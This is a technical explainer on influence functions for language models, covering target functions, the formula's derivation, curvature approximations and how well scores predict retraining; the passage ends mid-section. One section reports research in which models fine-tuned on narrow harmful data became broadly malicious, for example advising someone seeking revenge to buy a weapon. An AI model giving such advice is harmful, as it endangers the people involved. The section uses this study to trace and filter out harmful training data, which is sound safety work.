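# Tracing benchmark performance to training examples with influence scores, and how far the scores can be trusted

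## The question influence scores try to answer

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behaviour. A training example is one item of the training data, such as a web page or a mathematics problem with its worked solution. An attribution method gives each example an influence score for a chosen behaviour. A positive score means the method estimates that the example helped. Researchers use the scores to work out which kinds of data support a language model's abilities, such as arithmetic or programming.

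In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, on about 100,000 mathematics problems and 75,000 programming tasks. Afterwards the model could solve many short Python exercises. Influence scores are meant to answer questions such as whether the mathematics problems helped it do that.

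The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the mathematics problems and give both models the same Python exercises. If the model trained without them does worse, the mathematics helped. Testing mathematics as a whole takes one extra training run, or a handful to average out random differences between runs. But the interesting questions are usually more specific, such as whether hard problems helped more than easy ones, or which individual problems helped most. Each group of problems needs its own run, and testing every example separately would take 175,000 runs. Influence scores are an attempt to estimate the results of all those runs from a model that has already been trained.

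### What training does, and what retraining would change

A language model is a function that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-3-8B has about eight billion of them. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text. These products get very small, so researchers work with their logarithm, the log-likelihood. An answer with a probability of one half has a log-likelihood of about −0.69, and an answer with a probability of one tenth has about −2.30, so values nearer zero mean a more probable answer. In ordinary language-model training, the loss on a training example is its log-likelihood with the sign flipped, so lowering the loss makes the training texts more probable.

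Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer calculates a gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most influence scores use gradients because researchers can compare them across examples. If the step that lowers the loss on a geometry problem would also raise the log-likelihood of a correct Python program, the geometry problem appears to help with programming, at least for a step of that size.

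Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a very large, mostly unselected body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters on a much smaller, chosen set. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model whose training data is all public, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 1.6 billion tokens of data for the last stage, which includes fine-tuning. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some point in training. Many attribution methods use only the final checkpoint, while others add up gradients from several.

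The retraining counterfactual is what the model would have done if its developers had trained it again with some examples removed, added or reweighted. Training "without the mathematics" could mean dropping the mathematics problems from the mixture above, which shrinks the training set by more than half, or replacing them with more programming tasks, which keeps the size the same but gives the model extra practice at code. These two changes may give different results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence has no definite value until someone fixes the behaviour to measure, the change to the data and the training process that follows the change. They computed the effects exactly for a small image classifier, which ruled out approximation error, and found that removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings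 of the same examples.

Retraining also takes a lot of computing, even for small studies. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), an investigation of how language models generalise grammar, the retraining that checked the attributions took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor). Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that retraining once per example is infeasible for a large language model. They add that the effect of removing a single example is highly sensitive to chance differences between training runs, so even a researcher with unlimited computers would get a spread of answers rather than one number.

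Some attribution methods retrain the model on many different subsets of the data, then fit a simpler model that predicts the result for a new subset. *Concept Influence* (2026) contrasts these with gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of retraining from how sensitive the parameters are to the data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) say retraining methods give some of the best results, but rule them out for pretraining because even one run takes a lot of compute. That leaves gradient-based methods, chiefly the influence function, which gives a first-order estimate of what would change if the model were retrained on different data.

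### From a benchmark to a claim about data

Kou and colleagues' study covers the whole procedure, which starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a way to mark the answers. For programming, they used MBPP, a collection of about a thousand short Python tasks, each with three automatic tests. This choice limits the conclusions they can draw, since a model can be good at writing short Python functions but poor at maintaining a large program.

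The next step is to replace the benchmark result with a quantity that has a useful gradient. The result is a count of correct answers, and a tiny change in the parameters does not change which programs pass. Kou and colleagues therefore drew 100 questions that the model had answered correctly and used the mean log-likelihood of those answers instead. Each question with its answer is a query, and the mean is the target function, whose change the method attributes to the training data.

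The computer then scores each training example by comparing the gradient of the loss on that example with the gradient of the target function, after a correction for curvature. The correction accounts for how far the parameters move when an example's weight changes. A positive score means that giving the example slightly more weight should make the correct Python answers more probable, and a negative score means less probable. The score is a rate of change, not the number of benchmark questions the model gets right or wrong because of the example.

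Once every example has a score, the researchers can sort the training set from most helpful to most harmful. The top of the list is worth reading, but a list of 175,000 examples is too long to reveal much about the dataset as a whole. The researchers therefore also calculate category scores, which are the average scores of examples that share a label, such as mathematics or code, a particular source, or a level of difficulty. If hard mathematics problems have a higher category score than easy ones for the Python target function, the natural interpretation is that hard mathematics helps coding more, and a developer might put more of it into the next training set.

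The original question was whether the model would write worse Python without the mathematics problems. The computation instead estimates whether some answers the model already gets right would become slightly less probable if one problem at a time counted slightly less in training. The two results may well agree, but that has to be tested by experiment. After reading the category scores, Kou and colleagues tested it by changing the mix of data and training again.

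### Contribution and corroboration

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to trace a model's output to a source. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the output, while a contributive attribution points to a training source that strongly influenced the model to produce it. Influence scores are meant to provide the second kind, though people who hear that a method traces an answer to its sources tend to expect a document that states the answer.

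In Worledge and colleagues' running example, a model says that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer whether or not the page was in the training data. A document contributed to the answer only if it was in the training data and changed what the model does, but it need not mention the Moon's diameter. The distinction matters in law, one of the fields they discuss. A lawyer checking a machine-written filing needs sources that confirm it follows local law, while someone asking which documents the filing borrows its concepts from needs the training documents that contributed to it.

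Chang and colleagues measured how much corroboration and contribution can differ. They pretrained a model with eight billion parameters, gave it 5,415 factual prompts, and searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each prompt. Their search methods included TrackStar, their own gradient-based method, and BM25, a long-established formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. BM25 was much better at corroboration. It put a sentence stating the fact in its top ten for 77% of the facts, against 50% for TrackStar. To measure contribution, they gave the finished model one further training step on a retrieved sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's sentences raised that probability by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.41% for BM25's and 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact.

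It is odd at first that a sentence stating a fact should teach the fact less well than one that does not. Some of the high-scoring passages from the model's own pretraining data suggest why. For a prompt about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage states that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a good guess. Others only made a name or a common answer more familiar. The measurement does have a limit: an extra step on a finished model shows what a sentence adds now, and a sentence that mattered early in pretraining may add little by the end. (The vocabulary in this literature is a trap, too. Chang and colleagues reserve "attribution" for finding passages that state the fact, and call the effect on the model "influence".)

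The gap is even wider for reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on two models and searched the top 500 for the answers to factual and mathematical questions. For the model with seven billion parameters, the search found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the model with 35 billion, it found 30% and none. The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation with other numbers or in code. Whether mathematics problems helped a model write Python is therefore a question about contribution, since a mathematics problem will hardly ever contain the program the model wrote.

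A matching text is weaker evidence than either. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, which finds word-for-word overlaps between a model's output and its full training data within seconds. In one demonstration, it found a line of arithmetic from a model's correct answer to a competition problem in the data from the last training stage. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat such matches as causes of the output or as evidence supporting it. The model might have produced the same line without that document, because many others teach the same formula.

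### Where the method comes from

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are wrong. Later authors usually cite his 1974 paper. The function measures how much an estimate changes when one observation gets slightly more weight. One mistyped income can change the average of a sample by any amount, while the median barely moves. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique into modern machine learning, where the observation is a training example and the estimate is a model's prediction. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retraining. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

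Language models were too large for those computations until Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found an approximation of the curvature that took less computation and applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application had been to image models of 300 million parameters. They acknowledged that earlier work had found influence functions for neural networks "a poor match to the counterfactual that motivated them". They searched only a fraction of the pretraining text and left out fine-tuning. A year later, Chang and colleagues could score a whole pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. By November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues were training models with and without chosen material to see whether the high-scoring examples contain the property being studied. On average those examples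 were relevant, though they did not always contain the property.

### Repeating, predicting and deciding

How far a category score can be trusted depends on several issues that are easy to confuse. One is whether the scores repeat. Suppose a second team trains on the same data from a different random start, or draws another hundred benchmark questions, and recomputes the scores. If hard mathematics now ranks below easy mathematics, the first ranking was specific to one model and one draw of questions, and is little evidence about the data.

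Scores can be consistent and still fail to predict the effect of retraining, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Only actual retraining can test the predictions, and the evidence so far is mixed. Koh and Liang's digit classifier behaved as predicted, but Li, Zhao and colleagues got poor results in most settings when they tried influence functions on several tasks with language models (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024).

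Even if a score is reproducible and predictive, it may not justify a decision about what data to use. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model may not be the best ones to train it on next, because the model may have already learned all it can from them. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on all of these tasks, and simpler techniques were competitive, so a developer has to check whether influence scores choose data better than a method that needs less computation.

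## Turning a benchmark into a quantity that can be attributed

An influence score depends on how the benchmark result responds to a very small change in the model's parameters. Accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, almost always stays the same under such a change, but it can jump by a whole question when two answers are nearly tied. Its derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so using accuracy in the influence formula would give every training example a score of zero.

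The usual substitute is the mean log-likelihood of the correct answers:

f(θ) = (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, n is the number of queries, xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its correct answer. This quantity changes smoothly with the parameters, but it can move in the opposite direction to accuracy. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and a change in the training data affects two questions as follows.

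| | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, correct answer | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.054 |
| Question 2, correct answer | 0.45 | 0.44 | −0.022 |
| Question 2, rival answer | 0.40 | 0.46 | not in the formula |

The mean log-likelihood rises by about 0.016, while accuracy falls from 2/2 to 1/2. The gain on question 1 doesn't raise accuracy, because the model already answered that question correctly. On question 2, the likelihood of the correct answer barely changes, but the rival answer becomes more likely than the correct one. A training example with this effect would get a positive score even though it made the model get a question wrong.

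It therefore makes sense to use the substitute only to compute scores, and to check them with the original metric. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, does this and treats the scores as hypotheses until retraining has tested them.

### Which answers to score, and how much of them

Kou and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly. This is convenient for programming, where a task has countless correct solutions and the researcher has to pick one. But the scores then reflect only what supports answers the model already gets right. They can't show the value of a document that might teach the model to solve tasks it fails, because those tasks aren't among the queries.

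Even among correct answers, some contribute more to the gradient than others. Just before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a raw score, which it converts into a probability p. The log-likelihood of the correct token rises with its raw score at a rate of 1 − p. In the example above, that rate is 0.10 for question 1 and 0.55 for question 2, so questions the model is already sure of contribute little. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at a rate of 1 whatever the probability, so they do not shrink the contribution of these questions in this way. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses log-odds gradients instead of the usual loss gradients, though for scoring the training documents.

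Other researchers include wrong answers on purpose. Ruis and colleagues chose 40 factual questions so that each model got half right and half wrong, which let them study both successful and failed recall. When the query is a wrong answer that the model gave, a high score means that the document made the mistake more probable, so averaging scores across right and wrong answers would mix influence toward correct answers with influence toward mistakes. Separating the two also affected one of their findings. In the model with seven billion parameters, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones when Ruis and colleagues counted only the reasoning questions the model got right, but this difference disappeared when they included all the questions.

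For reasoning problems, researchers must also decide how much of the text to score. One of Ruis and colleagues' queries asks for (7 − 4) × 7, and the model works out 7 − 4 = 3, then 3 × 7 = 21, and then states the answer. By then 21 is almost certain, so the gradient of that final token is tiny and would mostly reflect the model's ability to copy a number from the line above. Leaving out the working and asking for 21 straight away would test a different skill. Ruis and colleagues scored the whole text, so their target function includes the phrasing as well as the calculation. When they compared documents' scores across questions, some of the similarity seemed to come from the formatting of the steps, though most came from the procedure.

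Log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so without a correction, a 300-token solution will usually outweigh a five-token one in the average. Ruis and colleagues divided each query's scores by the answer's information content, −log p(y), measured in nats (natural-log units). This gives the change in log-likelihood per nat, which makes scores for a short fact and a long calculation comparable. Dividing by the number of tokens or bytes is simpler, but it treats a predictable word and a surprising one as equally important.

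### Contrasting the correct answer with a wrong one

None of these choices brings the rival answer into the calculation. Sindlinger and colleagues did so by subtracting one influence score from another:

ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

Here z is a training example, s⁺ is a correct sentence and s⁻ is an incorrect one that differs from it as little as possible, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A document that merely makes sentences about boys more probable should raise both scores by a similar amount, and the subtraction removes most of its effect. What remains should be mainly about the grammar of the reflexive pronoun. If the scores are plain influence functions, the contrast is the same as using log p(s⁺) − log p(s⁻) as the target function. (Sindlinger and colleagues rescale their gradients to unit length, so for them the match is only approximate.)

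In the example above, the contrast on question 2 falls from 0.12 to −0.04, and the model starts to get the question wrong exactly when the contrast changes sign. Averaging over questions can still hide this. If question 1 has a single rival answer with all the remaining probability, its contrast rises by 0.75, and the mean over both questions rises by 0.29 while accuracy halves. The contrast is a better measure for each question, but a large gain on an easy question can still outweigh the loss of a close one. Computing the contrast also requires a suitable wrong answer. Multiple-choice benchmarks come with several, but a programming task has endless possible wrong programs and no obvious one to choose.

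### Queries from a fine-tuned model, documents from its base

Base models, which have only been pretrained, are often poor at following instructions, so they may do badly on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to the ability it tests. Ruis and colleagues therefore used the instruction-tuned versions of their models to generate the answers and compute the query gradients. They took the document gradients and the curvature from the base versions, because those are the models trained only on the pretraining documents. The score therefore combines gradients from two sets of parameters.

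This works only if a small shift in the base model's parameters would carry through fine-tuning unchanged. Ruis and colleagues make this assumption by treating the curvature of the fine-tuning stage as the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it was. They also leave out the fine-tuning data, so their scores will not reflect any part of the skill that the model learned at that stage.

*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) had already proposed a way to trace a fine-tuned model's predictions back to pretraining data, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended it to language models in which fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters. They treat fine-tuning as minimising the new loss plus a penalty, (α/2)‖θ − θ_base‖², for moving away from the base model. The score then becomes

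∇f(θ_tuned)ᵀ (H_tuned + αI)⁻¹ H_base⁻¹ ∇log p(z; θ_base)

where the two H's are the curvatures of the two training stages, and the signs follow the convention that positive means helpful. The new factor is the first inverse. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature λ, a fraction α/(λ + α) of the original shift survives. Where the fine-tuning loss is flat, nearly all of it survives and Ruis and colleagues' assumption is harmless. Where the loss is steep, fine-tuning mostly overwrites whatever the document contributed. Bao and colleagues found that their version traced facts to pretraining documents better than the single-stage formula did, so the assumption does seem to cost something. Their own method still requires the fine-tuned parameters to stay close to the base ones, which is less plausible after long training on reasoning problems than after a light round of instruction-tuning.

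### How closely likelihood follows accuracy

Making a set of correct answers more probable is not the same as being good at mathematics or programming, so Ruis and colleagues tested whether the examples that most raise this probability also matter for accuracy. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset that requires counting and arithmetic, and scored the examples against 50 validation questions. Then they removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned again, five times. Accuracy on the 50 questions averaged 0.38, compared with 0.57 when they removed 2,000 examples at random. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy was 0.74 after removing the 2,500 highest-scoring of 10,000 examples and 0.81 after removing 2,500 at random. This is good evidence that the probability of correct answers and accuracy are connected,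 although the experiments removed a quarter of the data and measured accuracy on the same questions used to compute the scores.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared a likelihood measure with the normal metric on 30 benchmarks, using models trained on 25 different collections of text. The measure is bits per byte, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models, and noise is how much one model's result varies over its last few checkpoints, both divided by the average result. Switching to likelihood raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. It also made small experiments more useful for predicting the results of larger ones. On MBPP, models of 150 million parameters ranked a pair of text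 collections in the same order as models of one billion parameters 68% of the time with the normal metric and 95% of the time with likelihood. This agreement improved on 90% of the benchmarks.

By Heineman and colleagues' definition, the same metric ranks both the small and the large models, so the 95% means only that likelihood in small models predicts likelihood in larger ones. In an experiment that bears more directly on accuracy, they used models of up to about one billion parameters to predict how a model with 13 billion would do, first predicting its likelihood and then converting that into the normal metric. For MBPP, the predicted likelihood was off by 1.0% and the predicted share of solved tasks by 23.6%. For GSM8K, the errors were 5.9% and 38.6%. On both, most of the error seems to have come from the conversion. But on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the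 prediction of accuracy was off by only 0.4%, and on the reading test SQuAD, likelihood was harder to predict than the normal metric (27.8% against 7.6%). How well likelihood can stand in for accuracy thus depends a good deal on the benchmark.

The worst cases are tasks that small models can hardly do, and these cause trouble for attribution too. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses will get about a quarter of the questions right, so a researcher who keeps only the correct answers will be computing influence scores for lucky guesses. Likelihood still varies among such models, which is why it helped Heineman and colleagues most on these tasks. But a correct program can become more probable because the model has learned to indent Python properly, long before it can solve any problems. Ruis and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing types of calculation that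 their models got right at least 80% of the time. These were two-step arithmetic, slopes and simple linear equations, so their findings are about skills the models had already largely mastered.

### Noise in the benchmark itself

Benchmark results also vary for reasons unrelated to the training data. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked. The total variance is the sum of the two. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, two models that each solve about half the tasks have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, if the comparison ignores which tasks each one solved. Comparing them task by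 task lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many attempts at each task lowers it further, to between 2 and 4. If a model scores three points lower after retraining without some category of data, the drop may therefore be due to noise.

In task-by-task comparisons, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. Using the log-likelihood of a fixed answer avoids prediction noise, because computing it involves no random sampling. In its advice on evaluation statistics, Anthropic recommends scoring a question by the probability of the correct option when the model answers without writing out its reasoning, and by the average over several sampled answers when the model reasons first. Attribution studies that score one written solution per question skip this averaging, so their scores depend partly on which solution the model happened to write. Data noise remains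 in either case, and Kou and colleagues' rankings changed when they used fewer queries.

Some noise also comes from the model, whose accuracy varies from one training checkpoint to the next. Heineman and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints.

### Targets that pick up generic wording

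The likelihood of an answer depends on every word in it, including words unrelated to the behaviour under study. In *Concept Influence*, for example, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of normal and extreme opinions, then asked it how to take revenge on someone. It recommended buying a weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy. When they used the likelihood of this answer as the target function, the influential training data clustered around themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

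They fix this by changing the target function. Each layer of the model turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction v in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice. The new target function is ⟨v, a(x; θ)⟩, which measures how strongly the activations a for a text x point in that direction. The rest of the influence calculation stays the same. For the revenge question, the influential themes became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, mostly from the extreme half of the training data.

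Kowal and colleagues then tested the method by retraining. They used two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Training on such narrow material can make a model malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate the answers for malice from 0 to 100. With Qwen, the concept target separated the examples better than the likelihood target on all four datasets. The rankings from the two targets correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets, even though the model, data and curvature method were the same. The choice of target function can therefore matter as much as any of the later approximations.

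The advantage was smaller on ordinary data. When Kowal and colleagues selected the safest examples from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, the concept target did slightly worse than the likelihood target for very small selections (within the margin of error) and better once they kept more than 10% of the data. The best result came from a much simpler method, which measures how strongly each training example activates the direction v. With 5% of the data, it matched the full dataset's instruction-following score of 67 and reduced the malice rating from about 2.3 to 0.8. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the gradient method took 1,170 seconds with the concept target and 1,161 with the likelihood target. Changing the target therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient method's running time.

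The right direction for a benchmark is less clear. Malice shows in almost any sentence of a malicious answer, whereas a correct solution to a mathematics problem can differ from a wrong one by a single digit. A direction that responds to mathematics as a topic would be active for both solutions.

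## Computing a score for every training example

After choosing a target function f, researchers estimate how much f would change if each training example counted slightly more in training. Most methods for doing this start from the influence function:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, L(z, θ) is the loss on it, ∇ stands for a gradient, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, the curvature of the average training loss. The ᵀ marks a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results, so I(z) is a single number.

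### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all N examples, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Giving one example z some extra weight ε changes the goal to minimising J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). An ε of 1/N has the same effect as adding a second copy of z, and an ε of −1/N removes z. Write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise the new quantity. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

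∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This is true for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε must also be zero. At ε = 0 that derivative gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

The first term contains H because H describes how ∇J changes as the parameters move. Differentiating the second term also produces a part multiplied by ε, which vanishes at ε = 0. Rearranging gives the movement of the parameters:

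dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The minus sign means that the parameters move in a direction that lowers the loss on z. The inverse curvature shortens the move in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because even a small move there greatly raises the loss on the other examples. When the parameters move by dθ/dε, f changes by ∇f(θ)ᵀ(dθ/dε) by the chain rule, which is the formula at the start.

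In this convention, f is a quantity we want to increase, such as the log-likelihood of correct answers, so a positive score means the example helps. The predicted change in f from removing z is −I(z)/N. Many papers use the loss on the query instead of its log-likelihood, which reverses the sign of ∇f. Their formulas either omit the minus sign or give helpful examples negative scores.

### An example with three training values

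For example, a model with a single parameter θ might be trained on the values 1, 2 and 6, with loss ½(θ − y)² on each value y. The average loss is smallest at the mean, θ = 3, and its second derivative is 1, so H = 1. The benchmark has one question, whose right answer is 4, and the target function is f = −½(θ − 4)². At θ = 3, f is −0.5 and its slope is +1, so a slightly larger θ would do better.

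| Training value | ∇L at θ = 3 | Score | Predicted change in f on removal | θ after retraining | True change in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −2 | +0.67 | 4 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +0.33 | 3.5 | +0.375 |
| 6 | −3 | +3 | −1.00 | 1.5 | −2.625 |

The scores put the three values in the right order, but their sizes are wrong. One reason is that the formula underestimates how far θ moves. Removing the value 1 moves θ from 3 to 4, the mean of 2 and 6, but the formula gives 3.67 because it uses the curvature of all three losses when only two remain.

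The other reason is that f is curved too. Its slope is 1 at θ = 3 but falls to zero at θ = 4, so increasing θ by 1 raises f by only 0.5. Decreasing θ to 1.5 lowers f by more than we would estimate from the slope at 3, because the slope gets steeper as θ decreases. The two errors partly cancel for the values 1 and 2, but add up for 6. With 100,000 training values instead of three, removing one would hardly change θ and both errors would be tiny, but removing a large group would make them significant again.

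### When training stops early

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a language model, because many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computing or avoid overfitting. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, H may then have directions with zero or negative curvature. H has no inverse if any direction is flat, and negative curvature gives the inverse the wrong sign in that direction, so a helpful example can get a harmful score.

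The standard fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. For the usual language-model loss, G has no negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small positive curvature in every direction, so G + λI always has an inverse.

The repaired formula can always be computed, but it is no longer obvious what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trained several kinds of network, deleted one random training example at a time, and compared the predicted changes with the results of retraining. For five image networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the predicted changes and those from retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, where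 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They deleted only 20 examples per network, so each figure is rough, but none of the five shows any sign of agreement.

The same predictions agreed much better with a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. It is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σ D(h(xᵢ; θ), h(xᵢ; θₛ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ denotes the parameters at the end of training and h(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output on training input xᵢ. D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new outputs are from the old ones, calculated from the loss itself. The first term therefore penalises changes to the model's predictions, and the last penalises changes to its parameters. Minimising the whole expression adjusts the finished model to fit z slightly better or worse while keeping everything else nearly the same. For the five image networks,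 the rank correlation with this quantity was between 0.52 and 0.99.

The three-value example shows how the two quantities differ. Suppose training had stopped at θ = 2. Removing the value 1 and then training to the end gives θ = 4. Training to the end with all three values gives θ = 3, so half of the move from 2 to 4 comes from the extra training. The proximal Bregman response (with λ = 0) excludes the extra training and gives 2.5, which the influence function estimates as 2.33.

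Bae and colleagues split the gap between the scores and the results of retraining into five parts. Three arise because the scores estimate a different quantity: the formula starts from the trained parameters instead of a fresh random start, damping keeps the parameters close to that starting point, and training has not converged. The other two are calculation errors, from treating the response as linear and from inverting the curvature only approximately. The first three were larger than these two in all the neural networks they tested, and lack of convergence was the largest in small two-layer language models.

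They argue that influence functions can be more useful than retraining because the functions leave out the effect of extra training, which has nothing to do with the deleted example. This is reasonable for someone looking for mislabelled examples in a finished model's training data. A developer choosing data for the next model has a different problem, because that model will be trained from scratch. Grosse and colleagues expect the formula to miss large reorganisations inside a model during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If mathematics problems helped a model develop a mechanism early in training that it later used for programming, the scores for those problems might not show it.

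Grosse and colleagues tested their calculations against the proximal Bregman response but did not settle how well that response reflects training. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also uses it as the reference, instead of the response to the reweighted training objective. A method that does well on this test computes the repaired formula accurately but may still predict retraining badly.

### Approximating the curvature

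For a model with eight billion parameters, H or G has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and would fill more than 100 exabytes at two bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided storing it by using an iterative calculation, but each step takes at least as long as computing a gradient, and an accurate answer can take thousands of steps. Researchers save a little time by first computing H⁻¹∇f, which is the same for every training example, and then taking its dot product with every training gradient. Each target function needs only one inversion, so averaging 100 queries into one target function takes one inversion instead of 100.

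The approach that takes the least compute ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score is then the negative dot product of two gradients, −∇f(θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ), known as gradient similarity. It measures how much f would rise, to first order, after one small step of ordinary gradient descent on z.

Leaving out the curvature can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and ∇f = (1, 1). Example A has the loss gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1). Gradient similarity gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing each parameter's contribution by its curvature changes the scores to 0.2 for A and 10 for B. A has the larger gradient, but it affects a parameter that the rest of the data constrains tightly, so A changes that parameter only slightly.

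EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, keeps much of the curvature by using the structure of a neural network. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices, each of which turns M inputs into P outputs. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to such a matrix is the product of two short lists, the inputs a and the gradient g with respect to the outputs. The entry in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ.

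EK-FAC ignores any curvature that links one weight matrix to another. Within a matrix, it first treats a and g as statistically independent, which splits the curvature into an M × M matrix for how the inputs vary together and a P × P matrix for how the output gradients vary together. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, the full curvature has about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries, while the two smaller matrices have 272 million in total. Because the independence assumption gives inaccurate curvature strengths, EK-FAC keeps only the directions from these two matrices and measures the strength along each direction from sampled gradients. That adds 64 million numbers for this layer, so the whole approximation takes about five times as much memory as the layer.

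Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, so they probably missed some of the influence that passes through those layers. In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative calculation and far faster.

The remaining computation is for the training gradients. Computing one for every document in a pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining, so repeating it for each query would be infeasible. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the query side of the calculation, with hardly any loss of accuracy, so that hundreds of queries fit in memory at once. The computer then calculates each training gradient once, scores it against all the queries, and discards it.

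### Saving compressed gradients

Each new query still requires another pass over the training data, unless the training gradients are saved on disk. One gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so saving them for Kou and colleagues' 175,000 examples would take 2.8 petabytes. Random projection shrinks each gradient to a few thousand numbers, each a random weighted sum of the original entries. Dot products between the projected gradients are roughly the same as between the originals.

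TRAK projects both the training and the query gradients and corrects for curvature in the smaller space:

(P∇f)ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (−P∇L)

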